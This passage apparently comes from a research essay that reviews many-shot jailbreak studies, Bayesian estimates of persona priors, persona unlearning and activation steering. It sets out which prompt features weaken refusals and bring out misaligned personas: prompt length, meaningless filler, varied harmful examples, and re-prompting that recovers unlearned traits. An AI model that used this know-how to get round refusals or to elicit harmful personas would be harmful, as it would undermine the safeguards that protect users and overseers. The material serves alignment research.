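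The difference is even larger once a persona dominates the model's responses. When each example triples the odds, about two more examples cut the remaining surprisal above the floor to a tenth. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the same reduction takes ten times as many examples in total, so a prompt with 30 examples would need 270 more.

Some of this slowdown may come from averaging over questions on which the model switches at different prompt lengths. Something similar happens with repeated attempts at the same requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a power law for a large population of prompts and an exponential curve once the hardest prompt in a small set dominates. Plotting each question separately would show how much averaging contributes.

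The slowdown may also occur because later examples repeat much of what earlier ones showed, the remaining competing personas fit the examples almost equally well, or the model gives less weight to older examples.

Anil and colleagues propose a mechanism based on averaging rather than belief updating. In their simplified model of a transformer, the network first condenses each example into a summary. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then averages these summaries, and the remaining layers use the average to answer the question. As the number of examples, n, grows, the success rate approaches a limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

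A Bayesian reader adds up evidence, so 40 examples count for twice as much as 20. Averaging 40 examples instead of 20 only gives a more precise estimate of a typical example. If real models average examples in this way, the limiting probability of some personas could be below one half, and no prompt would be long enough to make them dominant, even with a fairly high prior. This simplified model must be incomplete, because it predicts an exponent of 1 in most cases, while the measured exponents vary with model size. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real networks contain this mechanism.

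Their derivation has a second source of 1/n behaviour. The attention head also gives some weight to a marker at the start of the text, and this weight shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Part of the apparent effect of adding examples may therefore come from the added length.

### Long prompts without evidence

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested this possibility on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the prompt with different kinds of text and measured how often the model complied with 50 clearly harmful requests. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, they used sets of short, medium and long examples that filled the same space. Compliance followed the total length much more closely than the number of examples.

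The content of the examples mattered surprisingly little. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did. Repeating one example many times also weakened refusals, and so did meaningless text. In many cases, compliance rose with prompt length, fell, and then rose again near the longest prompts, a pattern that a power law cannot describe.

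Harmless examples could still be evidence of an assistant that never refuses, but meaningless text and the hundredth copy of the same example add no such evidence. The more likely explanation is that a large amount of preceding text weakens the habits that post-training instilled. The results also varied with the instruction that accompanied the filler, so length was not the only cause.

Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for examples from varied topics, contrary to the earlier result on Claude 2.0. They suggest the results differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. The two studies also tested somewhat different things, since the Claude 2.0 experiment measured whether examples carry over to a topic they don't cover.

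The base version of Llama 3.1 8B behaved much more as the Bayesian account predicts. Harmful examples increased harmful answers, and harmless examples did not. Instruction tuning made the model less susceptible to harmful examples but more susceptible to harmless ones. This is another reason to measure N* in base models, where prompt length by itself seems to have less effect.

The obvious control for any model is to repeat each measurement with neutral text of the same length and format. The working definition of N* includes b, the probability that the persona's alternatives give its recognisable answer. If long prompts change behaviour regardless of their content, b depends on length and has to be estimated from the neutral prompts.

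Suppose the persona gives that answer with probability a = 0.95, and b, the probability of that answer without the persona, rises from 0.02 in a short prompt to 0.30 in a very long one. The threshold for takeover, (a + b)/2, then rises from about 49% to about 63%. If half the answers look like the persona's at the longer length, its posterior probability is only (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 31%. Without the control, one would compare 50% with the short-prompt threshold of 49% and conclude that the persona had just taken over.

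The correction matters little for a persona that takes over after 5 examples, but when one seems to take over after 200, much of the apparent effect may be due to prompt length. Length probably also affects refusals more than other behaviours, since there is no obvious reason why filler that weakens refusals would also make a model call itself Voldemort or answer yes to a question about enjoying cruelty.

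### Newer models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, long series of examples that encouraged wrong answers to mathematics problems. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the longer these two did so, the less often the examples succeeded. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though no one had trained the models against these particular prompts. A takeover point for a reasoning model therefore means little unless one also fixes how long the model reasons.

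The most recent results go beyond compliance with harmful requests to broader changes in behaviour. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, many about unrelated subjects such as philosophy or the model's wishes. With eight examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time. The rate was below 1% when the same advice appeared as quoted reference material.

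We would expect this if the model is inferring who is speaking, because a quotation is evidence about someone else. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following could produce the same pattern. Length does not explain the pattern, at least in these short prompts, since harmless text of nearly the same length produced no misaligned answers.

Other models responded less or not at all. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 less than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but this was in a quick screening with 32 answers per condition, which could easily miss a true rate of several per cent. Several older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

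In Gemini, more examples eventually weakened the effect. With examples of reckless financial advice, the share of misaligned answers was about 40% with 2 to 8 examples, 27% with 16, and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the decline may be due to the particular examples added at the longer lengths. A long run of reckless advice may also help the model recognise that something is wrong.

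A persona with such a curve never appears in half the answers, so its N* would be recorded as greater than 64. A persona that the examples never brought out would get the same value, even though two examples produced the first persona in two out of five answers. Reporting the whole curve, including the shortest prompts, would distinguish the two cases.

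## Estimating a persona's prior from its response to examples

The power law describes many-shot curves reasonably well, but none of its constants is a prior. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a different curve, in which the prior is one of the constants to fit. If this curve holds for real models, a researcher could record how a model responds to increasing numbers of examples of a persona, fit the curve, and estimate how probable the persona was before the first example.

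### A curve with a prior in it

In its simplest form, the curve assumes two possible sources for the examples: the persona, with prior mass π, and all its alternatives together. As before, a and b are the probabilities that the persona and the alternatives give the demonstrated answer. After n examples, the model gives the next such answer with probability

p(n) = [π a^(Kn+1) + (1 − π) b^(Kn+1)] / [π a^(Kn) + (1 − π) b^(Kn)].

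The efficiency coefficient, K, is the number of full Bayesian updates equivalent to one example. Arora and colleagues added it because a model reads an example token by token, and some examples are more informative than others.

The formula is easier to interpret in two steps. First, the examples change the persona's posterior, q:

log [q / (1 − q)] = log [π / (1 − π)] + Kn log(a/b).

The model then answers as a blend of the two sources, p(n) = qa + (1 − q)b. This is the earlier log-odds formula with evidence rate κ = K log(a/b).

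For a persona with a small prior, the curve starts near b and levels off at a. Lowering the prior moves the rise to the right without changing its shape, and lowering K stretches the curve horizontally. With a = 0.9, b = 0.3, K = 0.5 and a prior of 1 in 1,000, the persona's posterior probability first exceeds one half at the 13th example. Making the prior ten times smaller delays this to the 17th, and halving K instead delays it to the 26th.

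The derivation assumes that every example supplies the same evidence. Real examples differ, so the fitted a, b and K are rough averages across them, and K also includes the effect of any discounting of older examples.

### Telling a low prior from slow learning

A single takeover point cannot show whether a persona started out improbable or the model learned slowly from its examples. Suppose persona A has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a K of 0.25, while persona B has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 and a K of 0.5. With a and b as before, both take over at the 26th example. The table shows how often each would give its recognisable answer.

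| Examples | Persona A (likelier, slower) | Persona B (rarer, faster) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 15 | 33% | 30% |
| 20 | 42% | 33% |
| 25 | 59% | 59% |
| 30 | 77% | 86% |
| 35 | 86% | 90% |

The whole curve distinguishes them, because B's rises twice as steeply. The steepness gives κ, and multiplying κ by the takeover point gives the initial deficit. But the curves never differ by more than about ten percentage points, so distinguishing them reliably by counting sampled answers would take a few hundred answers at each length. It takes fewer if the researcher records the probability the model assigns to each answer, as Arora and colleagues did.

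The early part of the curve is less informative. Well before takeover, the answer's probability is approximately

p(n) ≈ b + π(a − b)e^(κn).

This determines κ, but it gives only the product of the prior π and a − b, the amount by which the persona would eventually raise the answer's probability. A persona with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that would eventually raise the probability by 60 percentage points looks the same at this stage as one with a prior of 1 in 500 that would raise it by 30.

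Averaging over questions is a more serious problem because it can flatten the curve, as it may have done in the many-shot data. If persona B's takeover point varied between questions with a standard deviation of 5 examples, the average would almost match A's curve in the table. A fit to that average would put B's prior at around 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times too high. It is safer to fit each question separately, or at least to let the takeover point vary between questions.

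### Recovering a prior that is already known

The artificial dataset GINC can be used to check the method because the true prior of each of its five concepts is one fifth. Arora and colleagues trained small models with 1 to 16 layers on this kind of data, using about the same amount of compute for each. Models with at least three layers learned from examples. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, and were closer to uniform with longer examples. K also rose with example length, as expected if longer examples contain more evidence.

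This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because a fitting procedure that was insensitive to the prior might also return five similar numbers. Training the same models on a mixture where one concept supplies half the documents and another only 1% would show whether the method can recover a rare concept's prior, which ranking personas requires.

Arora and colleagues also compared their law with three others: the power law, a bounded power law that stays finite at zero examples, and a logistic function of the logarithm of the number of examples. They measured the typical error as a fraction of the average probability. When they fitted each law to the full curves, all four had errors of 0.027 or 0.028, so including a prior did not improve the fit.

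When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law. When fitted to the first 10%, the power law was slightly better than the Bayesian law, at 0.042 against 0.044.

The result also depended on an assumption that Arora and colleagues made to limit the number of constants, which was that each concept gives the same probability to examples from every other concept. Without it, the law fitted the full curves about as well as any other law but had the largest prediction error, 0.182. Quite different constants can evidently produce nearly the same curve over the fitted range, so a good fit does not guarantee that the fitted prior is right.

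### Real models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used two reasoning datasets, a set of harmful requests, and yes-or-no personality items about machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For each combination of model and dataset, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as would fit, up to about 8,000 tokens, and discarded the last tenth because many models deteriorated there.

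The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163. The logistic curve was slightly but significantly better at 0.160, and the two power laws had errors of 0.164 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian. The logistic curve has no prior and fits the same data at least as well, so interpreting the Bayesian law's constant as a prior needs other evidence.

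The averages combine datasets with very different errors. On the personality items, the Bayesian law's error in Llama 3.1 405B was between 0.008 and 0.015. On harmful requests, it was 0.35 in the same model and 1.2 in Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. The personality items are also closer to what the proposal needs. Arora and colleagues fitted the law jointly to answers that show each trait and answers that don't, so the resulting prior is, for instance, that of psychopathic answers relative to all others. This is the combined prior of every character who would answer psychopathically, not the prior of any particular one.

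### What post-training does to the fitted prior

If post-training only changed the probabilities of personas, a persona's initial deficit would change while its evidence rate and typical answers stayed the same. To test this, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the GINC models on text from one of the five concepts. Past a certain amount of training, the fitted prior moved abruptly to that concept, and larger models needed more training to reach this point. Fine-tuning mostly changed the prior at first, but more of it also reduced the probabilities that the disfavoured concepts gave to their own examples, which suggests the models were losing knowledge of those concepts.

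Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed more of the models' knowledge. Even the favoured concept's own examples became less probable under that concept. This can happen because DPO rewards a larger gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall.

Post-training also made the fitted constants less trustworthy. The Bayesian law's average error on the full curves rose from 0.028 after pretraining to 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the other laws' errors were about as large.

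Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted priors of harmful compliance and all three personality traits, but with enough examples the posteriors still approached certainty. The researchers take this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

K and a also changed in the paper's own fits, so "merely" is hard to defend. The ranges in the table cover answers with and without the trait.

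| Behaviour | K, base | K, instruct | a, base | a, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

For harmful requests, *a* is the probability of the opening words of a compliant answer. It levels off at 39% after instruction tuning, compared with 85% before. The posterior probability of the persona can therefore approach 100% while the probability of the behaviour stays much lower. A researcher who waited for the behaviour to reach 50% would record no takeover.

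On the personality items, K fell by more than half. Each example may still have supplied at least as much evidence, because κ also depends on the ratio of a to b. If b for machiavellianism were 0.4 in the base model and 0.01 in the instruction-tuned one (both values are invented), κ would rise from 0.07 to 0.31 nats despite the lower K. Such a rise would fit the conjecture of Wolf and colleagues that post-training makes a bad persona rarer but its text more revealing.

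The low values of a in the base model also make the prior hard to estimate. If the persona gives its typical answer 62% of the time and the alternatives give it 50% of the time, doubling the posterior from 25% to 50% raises the measured probability by only three percentage points. A small measurement error could therefore change the estimated prior severalfold. The base model may have been poor at answering quiz questions, in which case these items are a bad way to measure its priors.

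### Whose prior the curve measures

A fitted prior belongs to the model that read the examples. For a post-trained model, it combines what pretraining left behind with whatever post-training added:

log-odds after post-training = log-odds in the base model + shift from post-training.

The many-shot curve measures only the combined effect of how common the persona was originally and how much later training suppressed it. A large deficit could mean that the persona was always rare, or that it was common and developers trained hard against it.

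Post-training can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rude character has a prior of 1 in 100 in the base model and a medieval monk has a prior of 1 in 10,000. If post-training lowers the log-odds by 10 nats for the rude character and 2 nats for the monk, their deficits become about 14.6 and 11.2 nats, which makes the monk more probable. The base model's ranking can be relied on only among personas that post-training has affected by similar amounts.

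Questions about pretraining need to be tested on the base model, with material it handles well, such as dialogue or stories. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a similar method. They established a trait through example stories, then had a model continue a neutral scenario. Two to five stories worked better than one.

The post-trained model's prior is the relevant one for questions about how a deployed assistant might behave, even though it provides less evidence about where the persona came from.

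### Frequency in pretraining as a test

Fitting the law to base models does not show whether the fitted number corresponds to anything in the training data. The most direct check would be to vary how often a persona appears in pretraining and measure how many examples the model needs to adopt it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although several studies come close.

Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied the same question with numerical tasks. They prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor given T data points,

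average distance from the true task ≤ C log(1/π) / T + a smaller term.

Here π is the prior density at the true task, C is a constant, and the distance measures how differently two tasks predict each data point. To reach a given accuracy, T must grow roughly in proportion to log(1/π), as N* does. The result is an upper bound, so a model could learn a rare task faster than this.

Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression problems drawn from distributions with the same variance but different tails. Models trained on heavy-tailed distributions, which include more unusual problems, did worse on typical problems and better on problems far from the centre, as the theory predicts. The advantage disappeared when the training data contained few distinct problems. Models trained to predict the next value of a random process showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that rarity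 in pretraining makes a task harder to pick up from a prompt, but Azizian and Hasan measured the size of the errors, not the number of examples needed to reach a threshold.

An earlier study, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), varied the number of different tasks in training but not how often each one appeared.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) controlled how often a special task appeared in pretraining by inserting fresh instances of it into the training data of OLMo models at chosen rates. It found that wider models could learn rarer tasks, but it tested only whether a model had learned the task at all.

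Their result suggests that when a character appears very rarely, the model may give it a low prior and may also have learned too little about it to imitate it. In the Bayesian law, rarity lowers π, while learning too little lowers a and probably κ. Each of these changes delays takeover, so the experiment would again need whole curves to tell them apart.

Tice and colleagues studied the most closely related question, although they did not give their models a series of examples of misaligned behaviour. Their results are easier to compare as changes in log-odds from the ordinary base model, which chose the misaligned action 45% of the time.

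| Change to the training data | Misaligned actions | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% more text on misaligned AI | 51% | +0.24 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | −0.60 |
| About 1% more text on well-behaved AI | 9% | −2.11 |

The effects of equal amounts of added text differed almost ninefold, roughly as expected if the prior followed relative frequency. Ordinary training data already contains many stories of AI behaving badly and fewer of AI behaving well in high-stakes situations, so another 1% of the first kind adds proportionally less. But the extra text on misaligned AI had no effect on questions without matching documents, where both models stayed at 40%, so some of the rise may reflect memory of particular situations.

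Text about AI also changed the base models' choices more when Tice and colleagues added it only near the end of base-model training than when they spread it throughout. After post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on about a tenth as much of this text, all in a short final stage. The number of documents is therefore an imperfect guide to a persona's prior, even before post-training complicates the relationship.

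It is also unclear how long such changes last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews experiments with synthetic documents placed between pretraining and post-training. The effects survived reinforcement learning in some experiments, but in others they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, or weakened when it had to resist active pressure. Tice and colleagues found that their extra text did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so lowering the rate of misaligned choices does not necessarily make a misaligned persona harder to bring out by fine-tuning.

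Tice and colleagues released their models, so anyone could give each one a growing series of misaligned choices and compare the curves. If the extra text on well-behaved AI lowered the misaligned persona's log-odds by 2.1 nats and each example supplies 0.5 nats, that persona should take over about four examples later than in the ordinary base model. A delay of that size would support the proposal. If the curve became flatter instead of moving to the right, the text would have changed how much evidence each example supplies.

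An experiment with invented characters would better separate the effect of a character's frequency from the effect of its distinctiveness. A researcher could create many characters, randomly assign each a frequency from 1 in 1,000 documents to 1 in 1,000,000, and pretrain a model on a corpus where they appear at those frequencies. The Bayesian account predicts that each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2.3/κ examples to N*, or about five if κ is 0.5.

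### Making a persona hard to elicit

Researchers can also test what makes a persona accessible by deliberately making it less accessible. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to edit models' weights so that even an explicit instruction would not bring out a chosen persona. They call a persona inaccessible if its average strength stays below a set tolerance for every question that could reveal it and every system prompt that describes and requests it. The edited model may still contain information about what the persona is like.

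The experiments covered six post-trained models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona had a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful assistant for the impolite one. For each combination of model and persona, the model answered 400 questions twice, once as the persona and once as its counterpart.

PACE first computes a persona vector from the two kinds of answer. Then, for prompts that request the persona, training pushes the activation at the last token before the answer back along this vector, to or below the level that the counterpart's prompt produces. A second term in the training objective keeps the rest of the activation pointing in the same direction as the counterpart's, so that the model can still answer sensibly.

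The forgetting score runs from 0, when the requested persona dominates every answer, to 100, when a judge model detects no trace of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, PACE raised the score from 3.6 to 100 for sycophancy, from 3.7 to 100 for impoliteness, and from 13.1 to 93.6 for hallucination. The sycophancy score reached 77.9 in Gemma 4 12B and 52.8 in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, where Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. The edits also lowered Llama's average on four standard benchmarks from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 66.1, depending on the persona.

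Methods designed to remove particular texts did not reliably remove personas. After 30 training steps, one method made Llama much worse at reproducing its original impolite answers but raised the forgetting score only from 5.3 to 8.5, because the model could still be rude using different words. Another method reached a score of 73.7 by destroying the model's ability to write, so the judge could assess only 19 of its 250 responses.

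Some of PACE's high scores may also reflect evasion. When the system prompt called for contempt and the user asked about paying a medical bill, the edited Llama declined to give personal advice and offered general guidance. The response scored 100 for forgetting but only 50 for quality.

PACE's mechanism suggests that it mainly stops requests from triggering the behaviour, and it was not designed to erase knowledge of the persona. The training acts on the model's state just before it answers, and does not directly target its ability to continue a text already in the persona's voice. Stronger prompting recovered some of the behaviour. Li and colleagues had another model write five successive prompts to bring the persona back, and kept the strongest result for each question. The forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above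 90 for the other three.

Choosing the strongest of five attempts exaggerates the recovery. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of bringing out the persona, at least one of the five would succeed on 23% of questions. Even so, if a better-worded request brings the persona back, it is still present in the model.

These scores cannot show whether the edit lowered the persona's prior, because an instruction tests only one point on the curve. Based on the Bayesian law, researchers could learn more by giving the original and edited models a growing series of sycophantic answers. A lower prior would shift the curve to the right without changing its slope or ceiling. If the edit had made the model less responsive to the examples, the curve would be flatter, as it was after the training that Ackerman and Panickssery used against bad examples. A lower ceiling would mean that the model had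 partly lost the ability to be sycophantic, however many examples it read.

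## Predicting when a persona takes over, and comparing prompt length with distance inside the model

Fitting the whole many-shot curve can separate a low prior from slow learning, but only if the assumed curve has the right shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose a curve that also covers activation steering. Steering changes the network's internal activations directly, so their model raises the question of whether a persona that needs a long prompt is also far from the Assistant inside the network.

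### A formula for the takeover point

In their model, the persona's log-odds after N examples are

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−r).

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, before any examples or steering. Each unit of steering strength *m* adds *a* nats to the log-odds. The first example adds γ nats, and *r* (α in the paper) sets how quickly later examples lose weight. The letters *a* and *b* no longer stand for answer probabilities, as they did in earlier formulas. If *r* is zero and there is no steering, this is the familiar log-odds formula with γ as the evidence rate.

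The last term comes from two assumptions. First, each example showing the persona's typical answer counts equally against the alternatives, so the evidence would ordinarily grow in proportion to N. Second, the evidence has to be discounted to match the power law from many-shot experiments. If the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−r), the total from N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−r). With γ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the tenth example adds 0.18 nats and the fiftieth adds 0.11.

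The discount is an empirical correction and does not follow from Bayes' rule. It also does not closely match the power law that motivates it. Once a persona dominates, going from 100 to 200 examples would cut the remaining surprisal about 2,500-fold under this formula, but by only 19% under a power law with an exponent of 0.3. This mismatch matters little for the takeover point, which is in the middle of the curve.

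Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−r)).

Without steering, and with γ and r as before, a persona with b = −4 (a prior of about 1 in 56) takes over after about 20 examples, and one with b = −8 (about 1 in 3,000) takes over after about 53. Doubling the deficit therefore multiplies N* by 2.7, rather than by the 2 expected if every example counted equally.

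Prompt length still ranks personas correctly when they share the same γ and r. But a difference in r can now reverse a ranking, as a difference in the evidence rate can. If r were 0.5 for the more probable persona, that persona would need 64 examples and would take over after the rarer one.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each of their five persona datasets has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. The datasets cover psychopathy, machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is yes to half the statements and no to the rest, so a model cannot match it by agreeing with everything.

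They used 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples. At each length and steering strength, they drew 100 random series of examples and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They then fitted a, b, γ and r separately for each model and dataset.

On held-out data, the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. For takeover points, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. The formula also worked for a task with no persona, learning scrambled sentiment labels for financial news (0.96), though this took many more examples.

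These correlations are impressive, but they address a narrower question than the proposal does. The researchers left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, at every prompt length, and kept all the others. The test therefore shows that one can predict how steering will shift a persona's curve from its curves at other strengths. It doesn't show that one can predict behaviour at 100 examples from behaviour at 20, or the takeover point of an unmeasured persona. With only five personas, the correlation for takeover points is also weak evidence about differences between personas.

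In Llama, narcissism took over later than the other traits, so ranking the traits by N* would make it the least probable of the five. But small amounts of steering also had less effect on narcissism. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that its examples may carry a weaker signal. If so, its late takeover would be due to γ rather than b.

They also tried traits that models express readily, such as an interest in science or music. The curves kept the same general shape but sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier, and the correlation fell to 0.87. It's reassuring that one formula roughly covers common and rare traits. But the comparison is nearly circular as support for a link between N* and prior mass. These traits are called "high-prior" because the model already tends to give the matching answers before any examples, and a curve that starts higher will usually cross the halfway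 line sooner.

If b is above zero, the persona has already taken over before the first example, and N* is undefined. Negative steering still offers a way to rank such personas. For example, if a persona has b = 2 and each unit of steering adds 2 nats, steering it by −2 lowers its starting log-odds to −2. The persona then needs about 7 examples to take over again.

### What the fitted prior measures

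In this model, b is the quantity the proposal is meant to measure. But the researchers estimated it from the same curves that the formula describes, and never checked it against how often such characters appear in pretraining data. They call b a constant offset because it doesn't depend on the prompt, so it also includes any other effect that doesn't, such as that of post-training.

The formula also treats the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona. Suppose the ordinary Assistant misreads some questions and gives the psychopathic answer 5% of the time. The log-odds of that answer then start at about −2.9 whether the psychopath's prior is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The rarer persona's curve would stay flat for longer before rising. Because the formula has no constant for the Assistant's error rate, the fit would have to account for this difference through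 b, γ and r.

A proper check would estimate the prior without using examples, which is possible in small artificial systems. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, trained transformers on sequences from random sources, such as coins whose biases came from a known distribution. They had the trained network write 5,000 sequences with no prompt, estimated which source it was imitating in each one, and compared these estimates with the known distribution. The equivalent check for b would count how often each persona appears in a base model's unprompted texts. Even a handful of common personas would show whether b tracks anything measured independently of the curve.

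*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reuses the takeover formula for models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompt. It takes a different approach to making b less arbitrary, proposing that more complex hypotheses start with lower log-odds. If something similar held for personas, a simple stock character could have a larger b than a complicated one that appears just as often in the training data. However, the size of the complexity penalty is also a fitted constant.

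### Counter-evidence and redundant examples

All the examples in these experiments pointed towards the persona. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, studied mixed prompts in models that accept both text and images. They describe a post-trained model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Harmful examples add evidence for the harmful mode and benign examples subtract from it, so with h harmful and s benign examples

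log-odds = prior log-odds + αh − βs − redundancy,

where α and β are the average evidence from one example of each kind. The redundancy term is a sum over all pairs of harmful examples, and is larger when the two resemble each other.

They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, up to 12 examples and measured how often the models gave prohibited answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B with text prompts. The last column is calculated from the published rates, with the rate of harmful answers used as the posterior.

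| Harmful examples | Harmful answers | Evidence per added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | |
| 4 | 44% | 0.26 nats |
| 8 | 53% | 0.10 nats |
| 12 | 62% | 0.09 nats |

The rate is already 21% without examples because Zhang and colleagues altered the test questions to weaken refusals. That 21% is therefore useless as an estimate of the harmful mode's prior, though the change affects comparisons between prompts less.

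Benign examples had surprisingly little effect. Adding four of them to four harmful ones lowered the rate only from 44% to 39%, or about 0.05 nats per benign example, a fifth of what each harmful example had added. This is plausible if the safe mode usually gives benign answers and the harmful mode often does too, because a benign answer is then only weak evidence of which mode is active.

Redundancy made more difference. Eight examples from eight categories of harm produced harmful answers 59% of the time. Eight from a single category did so 44% of the time, the same rate as four examples under the default setting, which draws on four categories. N* for the same behaviour could therefore differ by a factor of two depending on how varied the examples are. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for variety in text-only models, so the size of this effect probably depends on where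 the examples come from.

The formula for redundancy can't hold for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. If each example supplied 0.26 nats and each pair overlapped by 0.02 nats, the fourteenth example would add no evidence for the harmful mode, and every later one would reduce it. Discounting by a power of N, as in the belief dynamics model, avoids this problem.

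Zhang and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve to part of their data and used it to predict the rest. In this curve, the log-odds depend linearly on the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt, how strongly they had been altered, and the number of categories. The predicted rates were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 3.5 points. This accuracy is useful, but the evidence per example in the table falls by more than half, which a linear term cannot reproduce. So a curve can have a small prediction error over 12 examples and still have the wrong shape, which can make the prior badly wrong.

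Their evidence for two modes comes from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activations, which they collected from responses to different prompts. They fitted statistical models with one to four clusters to these activations, and two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. But compliant responses and refusals are very different texts, so their activations would probably form two clusters whether or not the network compares two hypotheses about itself.

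### Steering strength as an exchange rate for examples

In the belief dynamics model, examples and steering add to the same log-odds, so one can replace the other. With no examples, the persona takes over at a steering strength of −b/a, which is a second measure of the persona's distance. The table shows how examples and steering trade off for the personas with b = −4 and b = −8, if each unit of steering adds 2 nats.

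| Steering strength | Examples needed, b = −4 | Examples needed, b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 53 |
| 1 | 7 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |

The first unit of steering reduces the number of examples needed by about 12 for one persona and 18 for the other. The trade-off between steering and prompt length is constant only when prompt length is measured in nats, and converting between examples and nats requires the fitted curve.

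If a ranking by steering strength agreed with a ranking by N*, this would be some evidence that both reflect the prior. But the two measures could also agree because they share an error. Both divide the same deficit by a sensitivity, and the two sensitivities may vary together. Narcissism responded weakly to both steering and examples, so both measures would exaggerate how rare it is.

Values of m are also hard to compare across steering vectors, because a longer vector has a larger effect at the same m. The typical size of activations also varies between layers and models, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's size. That puts strengths on a common scale but doesn't make every behaviour equally responsive. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) discusses earlier work in which steering worked much better for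 some concepts than for others, and pushed a few "anti-steerable" ones in the opposite direction. The distance to these concepts couldn't be measured with any positive amount of steering.

Steering also works only within a limited range. In Llama, the formula held for strengths between about −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, machiavellianism and narcissism datasets, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilism datasets. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even after very long series of examples. A persona with a large enough deficit might need steering so strong that the model's answers become random. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

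*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured examples and steering separately and found different limits. For broad targets, a few examples brought most of the improvement. Stronger steering kept increasing the target quality, but past a certain point the model wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well. For very specific targets, extra examples sometimes made results worse, and steering had smaller and less consistent effects.

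Examples and steering also probably work through different internal changes, even though their effects on the log-odds can add up neatly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. These had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length calculated from a single question. Adding even one example to the prompt abruptly changed the vector's direction.

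### The map of roles around the Assistant

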